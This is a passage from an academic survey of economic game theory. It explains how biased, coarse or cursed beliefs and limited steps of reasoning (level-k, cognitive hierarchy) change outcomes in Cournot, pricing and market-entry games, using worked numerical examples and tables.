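which is positive when h is small enough. The largest possible gain is p²/(72(2 − p)). That is 12.5% of Nash profit if rivals always notice, about 2% if they notice half the time and less than 0.1% if they notice one time in ten. Such a small advantage could easily disappear among the other reasons why some firms earn more than others.

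A bias may be harder to start than to maintain, because a stubborn firm does better once its type is established. In the table, when p is 0.5, the firm earns 8% more than Nash profit because rivals have learned to expect high output from firms in its position, even when they notice nothing unusual.

Overproduction by both firms requires more frequent observation. When each produces 0.4, even the harshest threat, to produce 1/2, deters a firm from cutting back only if its rival notices the cut at least 34% of the time.

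The advantage disappears if nobody can tell the types apart. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* explains why this happens when players know what others do and differ only in their beliefs about the game. Biased and accurate players then face the same mix of opponents' choices. The accurate player already has the best reply to that mix, so the biased player can't earn more. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) had reached the corresponding conclusion for preferences in *Evolution of Preferences*, where stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria if preferences are unobservable.

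They also found that a small chance of fully observing an opponent's preferences can destabilise even a strict Nash equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replies that all strict Nash equilibria are stable if the signal about preferences is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. So a rare but clear signal can matter more than a frequent but vague one. Moderate noise doesn't necessarily restore accuracy, since Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which players observe each other's types imperfectly and the population still fails to converge to payoff maximisation. Heifetz and colleagues don't extend this result to games in general, because games with noisy observation often have many equilibria with different implications.

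### Errors that fit what firms see

He and Libgober address the learning objection more directly by letting biased players learn. In their Cournot model, firms observe each other's output and a noisy market price. Accurate firms know how steeply the price falls as output rises. A few entrants are certain of a wrong slope and use the prices they see to estimate the intercept, the price at which demand would be zero.

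In the running example, the true slope is 1. An entrant that believes the slope is r produces 1/(1 + 2r) against a rival that knows the true slope. The most profitable error is r = 1/2, which leads the entrant to produce 1/2 and its rival 1/4, as in the Stackelberg outcome. The average price is 1/4. Seeing this price at a total output of 3/4, the entrant concludes that the intercept is 5/8 instead of 1. Given those beliefs, producing 1/2 appears to be the best reply to the rival's 1/4.

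This firm correctly predicts both its rival's output and the average price, so its ordinary results give it no reason to revise its belief. To find the error, it would have to vary its own output and notice that the price moves twice as much as it expected. A naive firm with α = 1/2 in NAE makes the same mistake, and He and Libgober's model includes a learning process that can sustain that mistake.

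The error can also spread through the whole population. In the running example, biased firms earn more than accurate ones whatever the mix of the two. They earn 0.125 against 0.111 when biased firms are rare, and 0.080 against 0.071 when accurate firms are rare. Once every firm is biased, each produces 0.4, and no rare newcomer can earn more than the others. By then, selection has reduced each firm's profit from 0.111 to 0.080.

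In NAE with identical goods, by contrast, each firm wants to be more naive than its rival, and profits approach zero. Here, firms stop trying to outdo each other in naivety because each learns one intercept from all its encounters and still uses it when it meets an unusual rival. It therefore reacts less strongly to that rival's output than a firm in NAE does, so further commitment is less profitable.

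He and Libgober also consider an "illusion of control", in which a firm thinks the price depends only on its own output. With suitable beliefs, this firm always produces 1/2 and earns the leader's profit against accurate rivals. When two such firms meet, they drive the price to zero, so the bias stops spreading once 2/11 of firms have it, because biased and accurate firms then earn the same.

### When learning makes a bias stronger

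A fixed belief can be a poor commitment if conditions change. He and Libgober therefore ask when a rare group of biased players can outperform an accurate majority across several versions of a game. They show that some biased model succeeds if commitment would earn more than the best symmetric Nash equilibrium in at least one version, and if players can use their results to tell the versions apart. The successful biased players hold a different illusion of control in each version, using their data to select the one that leads to the best commitment there.

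In one numerical example, accurate players are vulnerable only to biased players who learn which version of a game they face. The game has three actions and two equally likely versions. Accurate players earn 0.3 in one version and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.35. A biased entrant with a single fixed belief has a guaranteed average of at most 0.325, because a response that works well in one version works badly in the other. A biased entrant that learns which version it faces earns 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4.

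Learning can also make a bias more successful when it is common than when it is rare. He and Libgober describe two investors who each invest 1 or 2 units, with a return per unit proportional to their total investment. Suppose the return per unit equals the total and the second unit costs 5.5. Each investor does better by investing 1, whatever the other does, so two investors with accurate beliefs earn 2 each, although each would earn 2.5 if both invested 2.

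Suppose some players wrongly believe that a fixed loss of 5 reduces the return per unit. To explain the returns they see, they overestimate how much investment contributes. When these players are rare, they invest 2 against accurate partners who invest 1, and earn only 0.5. When they are common, they mostly see results from pairs that both invest 2, which makes their overestimate smaller. They still invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5, but invest only 1 with accurate partners, who earn 2. Because investing 1 is a dominant strategy, this cooperation requires players to misunderstand the game itself, not just their partner.

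### What would make the bias disappear

The half-slope error survives because the firm never considers the true slope. If entrants consider a range of slopes that includes the correct one, there is an equilibrium in which they learn the truth and earn the same as everyone else. He and Libgober show more generally that players who know what others do can't reliably outperform an accurate majority by considering additional possibilities unless they also rule out something true. A firm that ran price experiments and accepted the results would therefore lose its bias, even if it then earned less.

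The advantage can also disappear if rivals ignore the bias. It can disappear too if they react so slowly that owners replace the manager, or imitators copy someone else, before the gain arrives.

Pretence could also keep a false belief from lasting. A firm that convinced its rival that it would produce 1/2, but secretly produced 3/8, would earn 0.141, more than the 0.125 a committed leader earns. If pretenders became common, rivals would stop cutting their output when a firm seemed confident, and the genuinely overconfident would lose their advantage too. The signs of a bias must therefore be hard to fake. A manager's long public record is probably harder to fake than a boast.

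A false belief brings no strategic advantage when there is no rival to influence. *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* therefore predicts that owners of monopolies and of firms in perfectly competitive markets hire accurate executives. The paper also cites evidence from Chen and colleagues that public utilities and telecommunications companies hire relatively underconfident ones. Many utilities have no close competitor, so the model would predict accurate executives there, and something other than strategic advantage may explain the underconfidence.

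## Beliefs that are right on average but too coarse

A false belief can also last, whether or not it is profitable, because it agrees with the records its holder consults. For example, a firm may know how much its rival sells in an average month but misjudge how much the rival sells in a boom. Several solution concepts describe such mistakes by requiring beliefs to match some feature of actual play, often an average, and letting players be wrong about the rest.

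### What beliefs have to match

Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, proposed that players sort the situations they might face into classes and learn only how others behave on average in each class. Suppose situation s occurs with probability P(s), and the rival then takes action a with probability σ(a|s). A player's expectation for the class is

β(a) = Σ P(s)σ(a|s) / Σ P(s),

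where both sums run over the situations in the class. The player expects this average in every one of those situations and best-replies to it. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium (ABEE), the averages are the ones that the players' own choices produce. Common situations carry the most weight, so a player judges rare situations largely by what happens in common ones.

*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) gives several reasons why people might lump situations together. They may see only aggregate statistics, or notice only the salient features of past play. They may also simplify on purpose, because a few averages are easier to learn than a full account of what the rival does.

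*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) starts from private information. In its example, a buyer can pay $1,000 for a used car. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and agrees to sell only lemons. A buyer who correctly expects the seller to agree half the time, but ignores the link between the seller's agreement and the car's quality, values the car at $1,500 and buys it.

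In general, a cursed player knows how often rivals take each action, given the player's own information. The player's belief about what a rival with particular information will do is

χ × (the rival's average behaviour) + (1 − χ) × (what such a rival really does),

where χ lies between 0 and 1. At χ = 0 this gives Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual extension of Nash equilibrium to games with private information. At χ = 1 players are fully cursed and see no link between what rivals do and what they know. The car buyer values the car at $1,500χ and buys if χ exceeds 2/3.

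Fully cursed equilibrium is the special case of ABEE in which each player's classes correspond to the player's own private information. For values of χ between 0 and 1, Jehiel objects that nobody has explained where the belief would come from. To mix the average with the rival's true strategy, a player would have to know the true strategy, and could then best-reply to it. Eyster and Rabin also doubt that learning would produce exactly this mixture. They defend it as a practical tool because one number describes the mistake in any game, whereas an analyst who uses ABEE has to choose new classes for each game.

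Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, offer a framework that covers both concepts. Each player considers a set of models of the world, which may not include the true one, and ends up believing only the models that fit best. If an observation y has true probability p(y) and a model gives it probability m(y), the misfit is

Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/m(y)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The models that minimise it are the ones that make a long run of observations most likely. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given such a belief, and the strategies generate the data that the belief has to fit. He and Libgober's Cournot entrant, who is sure of the wrong slope and estimates the intercept from prices, holds a belief of this kind.

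An ABEE player can be described in this framework as someone convinced that the rival behaves identically throughout a class. Jehiel prefers to attribute the belief to coarse records rather than a fixed conviction. The distinction matters in practice because more detailed records would correct a player who had seen only averages, but not one who had ruled out the truth in advance.

Self-confirming equilibrium is looser, since beliefs must agree with everything a player observes but may be wrong about anything else. Esponda and Pouzo trace it to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. The closely related term "conjectural equilibrium" is often used when players see only a partial signal of the outcome, such as a price. To contrast self-confirming equilibrium with ABEE, Weber (2026), in *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena*, considers a player who sees a report of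 how often a group's members invest, but not what any one member does. Self-confirming equilibrium allows any belief about a particular member that is consistent with the report, while ABEE requires the player to use the group's average for that member.

### Why these concepts often return Nash play

If both firms know demand in the running Cournot example, all of these concepts still predict that each firm produces 1/3. There is only one situation, so the rival's average output across situations is its actual output. Neither firm has private information to neglect. A firm that knows demand can also work out its rival's output from the price, so a belief that agrees with the price must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove more generally that players play a Nash equilibrium if their models include the truth and their data leave only one possible account of the consequences of their actions.

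Self-confirming equilibrium allows many more outcomes if firms don't know how steeply the price falls as output rises. Suppose each firm produces 1/4, as in the joint optimum, and sees a price of 1/2. A firm may believe that each extra unit of its own output lowers the price by 2 instead of 1. It then expects to earn q(1 − 2q) from producing q, so 1/4 looks optimal, and the price it expects at that output matches the price it sees. Similar beliefs support any pair of positive outputs that leaves a positive price. So whether the concept predicts Nash play or allows almost any outcome depends on what firms already know.

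Even when firms have private information, cursed equilibrium can coincide with Bayesian Nash equilibrium. *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021) studies firms that know their own costs but not their rivals'. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each firm responds to its rival's average cost. A cursed firm would do the same, because the rival's cost matters to it only through the rival's output. Eyster and Rabin prove that the two concepts coincide whenever learning a rival's information would not change the payoff a player expects from any given set of actions.

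In linear Cournot competition, they coincide even if rivals know something about demand. Let the price be θ − q1 − q2, where θ is uncertain. Firm 1's expected profit, given its own information, is

q1(E[θ] − E[q2] − q1).

Only the two averages enter, so a firm loses nothing by ignoring how its rival's output varies with θ.

Cursedness does matter if firms are unsure of the slope. Let the price be 1 − s(q1 + q2), where s is equally likely to be 1/2 or 3/2 and only firm 1 knows which. Firm 1 produces more when the slope is small, which is when its output lowers the price least. If firm 2 understands this, it produces 1/3. A fully cursed firm 2 ignores the link between firm 1's output and the slope, so it overestimates how much that output lowers the price and is too cautious, producing only 2/9. Its profit falls from 0.111 to 0.086, and firm 1's rises from 0.194 to 0.235.

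*Cursed Equilibrium* treats an action a player has seen much like one the player only imagines. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) modifies the concept so that players draw inferences from actions they observe but still neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal. Under this version, a Cournot follower that sees an informed leader produce a lot concludes that demand is probably high.

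### When demand varies

Coarse beliefs change Cournot competition when demand varies and firms lump the demand levels together in predicting their rival's output. Suppose the price is θ − q1 − q2, where θ is equally likely to be 9 (a slump) or 15 (a boom). Both firms know θ before they choose their outputs, q1 and q2. In the Nash equilibrium each produces θ/3, which is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom.

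Now suppose each firm knows only that its rival produces m on average, and expects m in both states of demand. It produces (θ − m)/2, which averages (12 − m)/2 over the two states. The belief is right on average only if m = (12 − m)/2, so m = 4. Each firm then produces 2.5 in a slump and 5.5 in a boom.

| | Output of each firm, slump | Output of each firm, boom | Price, slump | Price, boom | Average profit of each firm |
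|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Both expect average output | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither knows demand | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

This is ABEE with both states in one class. It differs from cursed equilibrium because both firms know demand, so a cursed firm would know its rival's average output at that level. It also differs from ignorance of demand, since uninformed firms would produce 4 in both states. Jehiel makes the same point with a pair of two-action games. A player who lumps the games together can still choose a different action in each, and the outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium of either the original games or a version in which players can't tell them apart.

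Outputs swing more than in the Nash equilibrium because each firm misses part of its rival's reaction. In a boom, a firm with accurate beliefs expects its rival to expand and holds back a little. A firm with coarse beliefs doesn't, so both firms expand too much. In a slump, both cut back too far because neither expects the other to cut. The firms are therefore wishful in booms and pessimistic in slumps. In a slump, each expects its rival to produce 4, but the rival produces 2.5. If demand were always 9, biased-belief equilibrium with monotone beliefs would exclude this slump outcome, because each firm produces less than its best reply of 3.25. Coarse beliefs allow it because they don't have to be profitable at each level of demand.

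The firms' total output still averages 8, so we can't distinguish them from accurate firms by average output, but we can by how output varies with demand or by the firms' own accounts. Each firm expects to earn 6.25 in a slump and 30.25 in a boom, an average of 18.25, but earns 10 and 22. ABEE assumes that firms consult a summary of past output without using their profits to check it. Eyster and Rabin similarly suggest that players might learn to be fully cursed by observing what earlier players did but not what they earned.

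Coarse beliefs hurt the firms when both hold them, but they can help a firm that is the only one to hold them. The next table gives average profits after both firms have adjusted, with firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 accurate | Firm 2 coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 accurate | 17, 17 | 16.6, 17.1 |
| Firm 1 coarse | 17.1, 16.6 | 16, 16 |

A coarse firm facing an accurate rival still produces 2.5 and 5.5, while the rival produces 3.25 and 4.75. The coarse firm gains because its rival produces less in booms, when sales are worth most. Each firm does best by being accurate if its rival is coarse, and coarse if its rival is accurate. This fits He and Libgober's finding that analogy-based reasoning can enter an accurate population and persist alongside it. The advantage in this example is less than 1% of profit, so it would be easy to overlook.

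Strategic complements reverse the effect on behaviour. In the pricing game, let the cost of travelling the whole street be 3 or 5 with equal probability. A firm's best reply is half the sum of this cost and its rival's price, and the Nash prices are again 3 and 5. A firm that always expects the average price of 4 charges 3.5 or 4.5. When the travel cost is high, it raises its price too little because it does not expect its rival's increase, which would have led it to charge more.

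In general, if a firm's best reply changes by β for each unit change in its rival's choice, coarse beliefs multiply the gap between the firm's choices in the two states by 1 − β. This factor is 3/2 in the quantity game and 1/2 in the pricing game. Firms with coarse beliefs overreact to a shock under substitutes because they ignore the reactions that dampen it, and they underreact under complements because they ignore the reactions that amplify it.

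Beliefs based on averages can also make one pair's behaviour affect another's. In Weber's model, workers judge colleagues in their own department individually but expect a colleague from another department to exert that department's average effort. Efforts are strategic complements, so putting two hard workers together can raise their department's average and lead outsiders who work with its other members to work harder. If efforts were strategic substitutes, the higher average would lead those outsiders to work less.

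### Letting an algorithm decide what to lump together

ABEE takes the classes as given. In Spiegler and Waizmann's cross-validation equilibrium, each firm's machine-learning tool selects them by either separating or pooling its noisy records of the rival's output at different levels of demand. The firms' choices in turn generate the output that the tools predict.

Pooling the levels of demand discards real differences between them but also averages out errors. The tool therefore separates the levels if the errors in its record vary less than the rival's expected output does, and pools them if the errors vary more. As the errors shrink to zero, the outcome approaches an ABEE with the finest classes the tool is allowed to use.

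Let λ be the chance that a firm's tool separates the levels. In the example with demand of 9 or 15, expected output differs between the two states by

6/(2 + λ),

which rises from 2 to 3 as λ falls from 1 to 0. Noisier records make pooling more likely, so they make output respond more strongly to demand. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, λ is about 0.86 and the difference is 2.1. With a standard deviation of 2, λ is about 0.59 and the difference is 2.3. Average output stays at 4 throughout.

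Spiegler and Waizmann also conclude that prices become more volatile than in the Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't follow from the result about quantities. Each firm produces half of θ minus its prediction, so the price equals the average of the two firms' predictions. When both tools pool, the predictions don't respond to demand, and neither does the price. The expected price differs between the two states by

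6λ/(2 + λ),

which falls from 2 to 0 as λ falls from 1 to 0.

Errors in the records add random movement to prices, and this can outweigh the smaller response to demand. With two levels of demand and errors with a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the price is about 1.75, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. But with a hundred equally likely levels of demand and the same overall variance, the tools almost always pool, the errors nearly cancel in the average, and the variance of the price falls to about 0.02. The claim about prices is therefore not true in general, even though output varies more than at Nash in both cases.

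The result for quantities depends on what the tool predicts. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* mentions an alternative in which the tool predicts residual demand, θ minus the rival's output. A firm whose tool pooled this variable would always produce 4, as if it didn't know the state of demand. The price would be 1 in a slump and 7 in a boom. In this version, pooling makes prices swing more than at Nash and quantities swing less.

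Substitutes and complements also differ in how the two firms' tools influence each other. Under substitutes, a firm whose tool pools the levels overreacts to demand, which makes its output more variable and makes it more useful for its rival's tool to separate the levels. Spiegler and Waizmann show that there is only one equilibrium in which both firms behave alike, but that there may be others in which they behave differently. In one example, the firms are identical, but one tool separates the levels 94% of the time and the other 47%.

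The best replies in that example have a slope of −0.85, steeper than the −1/2 of the running Cournot game. The same thing can happen at −1/2 if there are many levels of demand. In the two-state example, a coarse firm's output varies by 3 and its accurate rival's by only 1.5. Moderate errors can make the larger difference worth learning but not the smaller one, which keeps one firm accurate and the other coarse.

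Under complements, pooling reinforces itself. When one team member's tool pools, that member varies their effort less, so the partner's tool gains less by separating. Spiegler and Waizmann find examples with three equilibria in which both members behave alike, even though the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Two identical teams could respond very differently to changing conditions because one happened to settle on coarse predictions and the other on fine ones.

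### Cursed reasoning without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players have enough experience to know how often rivals take each action, yet haven't noticed a mistake that costs them money. These assumptions seem to conflict, and in auction experiments the mistake fades among very experienced bidders. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) therefore keeps the error in reasoning and drops the assumption that players know the distribution of play.

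Their concept adapts rationalizability to cursed players, who use the overall probability of each rival action but treat the action as unrelated to the state of the world. It starts with all actions and, in each round, removes those that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about how rivals choose among their remaining actions. The actions that survive every round are cursed-rationalizable.

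An entry game shows what this adds. The state is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 knows the state and earns 1 from participating if it is good and −1 if it is bad, so player 1 participates only in the good state. Player 2 doesn't know the state and gets nothing from staying out. Entering pays player 2 the following amounts:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
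| Player 1 participates | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 stays out | −1 | −5 |

A player 2 who reasons correctly sees that player 1 will be absent exactly when the state is bad. Entering therefore has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so player 2 stays out.

A fully cursed player 2 also works out that player 1 will participate with probability 3/4, but doesn't treat player 1's absence as a sign of a bad state. Player 2 therefore expects to lose 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2 on average when entering without player 1. Entering appears to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4 overall, so player 2 enters.

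Player 1's incentives determine what player 1 will do, so player 2 needs no experience of player 1's behaviour, whether player 2 reasons correctly or is fully cursed. Correct reasoning allows only staying out, while fully cursed reasoning allows only entering, and this difference comes entirely from the error in reasoning. An experiment with this structure could therefore reveal cursedness even if its participants had never played before.

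Cohen and Li prove that cursed players reason like ordinary players in a different game, in which each payoff is averaged over the states. Player 2's averaged payoff from entering is 1 if player 1 participates and −2 if not. The equivalence also implies that cursed and ordinary rationalizability coincide in linear Cournot competition when only the intercept is uncertain, because averaging over the intercept leaves each firm's incentives unchanged.

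Dropping the equilibrium requirement can allow many more outcomes. In one of Cohen and Li's betting games, both players decline to bet in the only cursed equilibrium. Without that requirement, fully cursed players could take any action except those that are worse than declining no matter what the rival does. Each bet makes sense given some belief about the rival, but the beliefs that justify all the bets can't be true together.

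Strategic complements limit this problem. Cohen and Li prove that, in finite games of complements, each player has a highest and a lowest surviving action for any given information. The result is a cursed equilibrium if everyone plays their highest surviving action, or if everyone plays their lowest. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore doesn't widen the range of possible behaviour.

The proof works under complements because the highest action a player can justify is a response to the highest actions of the others. Each round lowers these upper limits until they stop moving. At that point, every player's limit is a cursed response to the others' limits, so the limits form an equilibrium. Under substitutes, a player's highest action is a response to the others' lowest actions, so the upper limits needn't form an equilibrium.

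Cohen and Li's theorem covers substitutes when there are two players, though they don't state this as a separate result. Under the theorem, we can rank each player's actions in either direction, and reversing one player's ranking turns substitutes into complements. The extreme equilibria then pair one player's highest surviving action with the other's lowest. In Cournot competition with two firms and known demand, both extreme equilibria coincide with the Nash equilibrium.

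The result fails with three firms. If everyone knows demand, cursed rationalizability is the same as ordinary rationalizability, and every quantity from 0 to 1/2 survives in the running example, although the only equilibrium has each firm producing 1/4. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore makes predictions much less precise in a quantity game with three or more firms, even when no one makes an error about private information.

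## Few steps of reasoning and random errors

Level-k reasoning, like cursed rationalizability, doesn't require players to have experience of how others behave. It makes much sharper predictions because it fixes where the reasoning starts and how many steps each player takes. Stahl and Wilson and, separately, Nagel developed it in the mid-1990s to explain how people play unfamiliar games, such as one in which each player tries to guess a fraction of the average guess.

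In most versions of the theory, level-0 players choose at random. A level-k player best-replies to level k − 1, so everyone above level 0 believes that the others reason exactly one step less than they do.

### Two paths towards equilibrium

Suppose a level-0 firm produces 1/2 on average in the running Cournot example. Only the average matters, because the rival's expected profit doesn't depend on how the level-0 firm's output varies around it. In the pricing game, let a level-0 firm charge 2 on average.

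| Level | Cournot output | Price in the pricing game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 1.063 |
| Nash | 0.333 | 1.000 |

If β is the slope of the best reply and d0 is the distance of level 0 from the Nash value, then level k is at a distance of

dk = β^k × d0.

Each extra step of reasoning halves the distance from the Nash equilibrium in both games. Under substitutes, where β is negative, each step also switches the choice to the other side of the equilibrium, while under complements every level stays above the Nash price.

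Two level-1 firms produce 1/4 each in the Cournot game, which maximizes their joint profit. Each expects its rival to produce 1/2 and the price to be 1/4, but the price turns out to be 1/2 and each earns 1/8. An observer could easily mistake this for collusion. Biased-belief equilibrium (BBE) with monotone beliefs excludes the outcome, but level-k allows it because the mistake doesn't have to be profitable or persist into a second round.

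A level-2 firm that meets a level-1 firm correctly predicts its rival's output. It produces 3/8 and earns 0.141, while the level-1 firm earns 0.094. But if two level-2 firms meet, each underestimates the other's output, and both earn 0.094.

### Allowing for several kinds of rival

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace the belief that everyone else is exactly one level lower. In their model, a player who takes k steps of thinking knows the relative numbers of players who take 0, 1, and so on up to k − 1 steps. The player's only mistake about these numbers is to assume that nobody else takes k steps or more. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

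f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because it makes each further step rarer relative to the one before, as limits on working memory might.

This change removes the alternation in the Cournot game when τ = 1.5. A one-step firm still produces 0.25. A two-step firm expects some rivals to produce 0.5 and others 0.25, for an average of 0.35, so it produces 0.325. A three-step firm produces 0.329, and further steps bring output close to 0.330. Every firm that thinks at least one step therefore produces less than the equilibrium output of 1/3, because it allows for the high average output of the firms that don't think. A two-step firm produces more than 1/3 only if τ is above 2. In the pricing game, one-, two-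 and three-step firms charge 1.5, 1.35 and 1.30, and prices approach 1.27 with further steps.

In a cognitive hierarchy, players who take more steps of reasoning have more accurate beliefs about the population. But in the level-k theory, a high-level player is convinced that everyone else is almost as sophisticated, and this belief can be further from the truth than a level-1 player's.

### When naive players move the average

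If all firms reason at the same level, the same share of the starting gap from equilibrium remains in both games. Whether the firms' choices are strategic substitutes or complements matters when firms reason at different levels. If half the firms are at level 1 and half at level 2, average output in the Cournot game is 0.3125, which leaves 12.5% of the starting gap, while the average price in the pricing game is 1.375, which leaves 37.5%.

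The next table gives the remaining gap as a percentage of the starting gap. A minus sign means the average has crossed to the other side of the Nash value.

| Population | Cournot | Pricing |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 1 | −50% | +50% |
| All at level 2 | +25% | +25% |
| Half at each level | −12.5% | +37.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | +4% | +53% |
| Same, without zero-step players | −24% | +40% |

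Individual firms are no closer to equilibrium under substitutes. In the equal mix, a firm's choice is on average 37.5% of the starting gap away from the Nash value in both games, but in the Cournot game the two levels err in opposite directions, so their errors offset each other in the average. The last two rows show how much this cancellation can depend on the mix. Average Cournot output is almost exactly the Nash value if 22% of firms actually choose at random, but noticeably below it if the zero-step firms exist only in other firms' beliefs.

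Strategic substitutes also weaken the effect of naive players when the others understand the situation perfectly. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) find that in economies where people differ in their ability to form expectations, naive agents have a disproportionately large effect on the equilibrium if actions are strategic complements.

The linear examples show the reason. Let a share n of firms be naive and choose a fixed distance e from the Nash value. The rest are sophisticated, know the average choice in the population and best-reply to it. If D is the distance of that average from the Nash value, then D = ne + (1 − n)βD, so

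D = ne / (1 − (1 − n)β).

If β were zero, naive firms would move the average choice in proportion to their share of all firms. Their effect is larger than that when β is positive and smaller when β is negative. Suppose half the firms are naive and choose as level-1 players do. In the pricing game, the naive firms charge 1.5 and the sophisticated firms charge 1.17, because a firm that knows others are charging more than the Nash price wants to charge more too. The average price is 1.33, two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the naive one. In the Cournot game, the naive firms produce 0.25 and the sophisticated firms partly make up for this by producing 0.35. Average output is 0.30, only two-fifths of the way from the Nash quantity to the naive one.

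Camerer and Fehr, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, apply similar reasoning to selfishness. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the majority a reason to copy it.

### Entry that looks like equilibrium

Market-entry games are the best-known case in which people come close to equilibrium without any obvious way of reaching it. Many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In the version that Camerer and colleagues analyse, an entrant earns 1 if the share of firms that enter is no larger than demand, d, and nothing otherwise. A firm that stays out earns 0.5. Entry decisions are strategic substitutes, since a firm has less reason to enter when it expects more of the others to enter. In equilibrium, the share that enters equals d.

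In experiments, entry rises steadily with demand even when players can't communicate and have had no chance to learn. Kahneman wrote of an early trial that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". The match with equilibrium isn't perfect, however, because too many players enter when demand is low and too few when it is high.

A cognitive hierarchy produces both patterns. Zero-step players enter half the time. One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they enter if demand is above 50%. With τ = 1.5, two-step players expect these two groups to leave room in the market when demand is between 20% and 50% or above 80%, so they enter in those cases. Players who take more steps likewise enter where they expect room and stay out where they expect crowding. Everyone decides at once, but players who take more steps act as if they had watched those who take fewer go first.

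For a very large population with τ = 1.5, the model gives the following shares:

| Demand | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that enters | 11% | 36% | 41% | 59% | 64% | 89% |

The errors at low and high demand come from the zero-step players, who ignore demand. Camerer and colleagues prove that predicted entry never falls as demand rises if τ is below about 1.25. Above that value, predicted entry can dip slightly as demand passes 50%.

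Level-k reasoning does much worse here. Level-1 players enter when demand is above 50%. Level-2 players expect everyone to do this, so they enter only when demand is below 50%. Level-3 players behave like level-1 players, and the pattern keeps alternating at higher levels. For any given mix of levels, average entry therefore takes one value below 50% demand and another above it, instead of rising smoothly with demand.

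The Cournot game has the same problem with three firms. Each firm now has two rivals, so an increase of 0.1 in what it expects each of them to produce lowers its best reply by 0.1, rather than by 0.05 as with two firms. If level-0 firms average 1/2, level 1 produces nothing, level 2 produces 1/2, level 3 produces nothing, and so on, never approaching the Nash quantity of 1/4. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the first three steps give 0, 0.30 and 0.27. Under strategic substitutes, a player who believes that rivals are a mixture of levels reacts less strongly than one who believes they are all at the same level.

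Limited reasoning also affects who leads a market. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) studies a duopoly in which firms choose when to commit to a quantity. For realistic values of τ, the Stackelberg outcomes disappear. Either both firms produce the Cournot quantities, sometimes after a delay, or one firm commits first to a quantity between the Cournot and Stackelberg leader levels. An intermediate quantity makes sense when the rival may not respond, as it does when rivals only sometimes notice a stubborn firm.

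### How much these models can fit

Level-k lets the analyst choose what level 0 does and how many players are at each level. If level-0 firms average 1/4 instead of 1/2 in the Cournot game, level 1 produces 3/8, which is what level 2 produced before. An analyst who could choose level 0 after seeing the data could explain any output from 0 to 1/2 as the choice of a level-1 firm. The alternating path is therefore a prediction only if level 0 is fixed in advance.

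Camerer and colleagues assume that level 0 players choose every action with equal probability, leaving only τ to estimate. Across 60 games, their median estimate of τ is 1.55, and half of the estimates lie between 0.98 and 2.21. A few are zero and five are 4 or more, so τ varies across games. A more flexible distribution of steps adds little. Letting the share of players at each step vary freely, up to seven steps, improves the fit by less than 1% in four of five data sets, and *Cognitive Hierarchy* also reports only a marginal improvement.

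The model's accuracy in the entry games depends heavily on the data used to estimate τ. When Camerer and colleagues estimate τ from the entry data, the model's mean squared error is 0.0005, about a tenth of the Nash error of 0.0049. When they estimate it from their other data sets, the error is 0.0046, hardly better than Nash. The model keeps a clear advantage in three sets of games with two to four actions, where Nash equilibrium predicts badly.

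A similar question arises when they use the model to explain why prices in an experiment by Fehr and Tyran were near equilibrium under substitutes but not under complements. With τ = 1.5, the model matches the median price in three of four groups. But the best estimates of τ are 2.6 under substitutes and 0.6 under complements. People may have thought harder under substitutes, where misjudging others was more costly, so the strategic relation may not explain the whole difference.

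The model can also fail badly. In three of the games, many people chose the Nash action although no number of thinking steps leads to it. The model fit these games best with τ set to zero, which treats everyone as choosing at random.

### Noisy choices and noisy beliefs

Players who reason only a few steps ahead hold definite but mistaken beliefs. Other solution concepts keep play close to equilibrium but add random error to players' choices, beliefs or both.

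| Concept | Beliefs | Choices | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) | correct | better actions more often | sensitivity to payoffs |
| Noisy belief equilibrium (NBE) | random, centred on the truth | best replies | spread of beliefs |
| M equilibrium | wrong, but rank actions correctly | better actions more often | nothing, but it predicts a set |

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced QRE in 1995. In its most common form, called logit, a player chooses action a with probability

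exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

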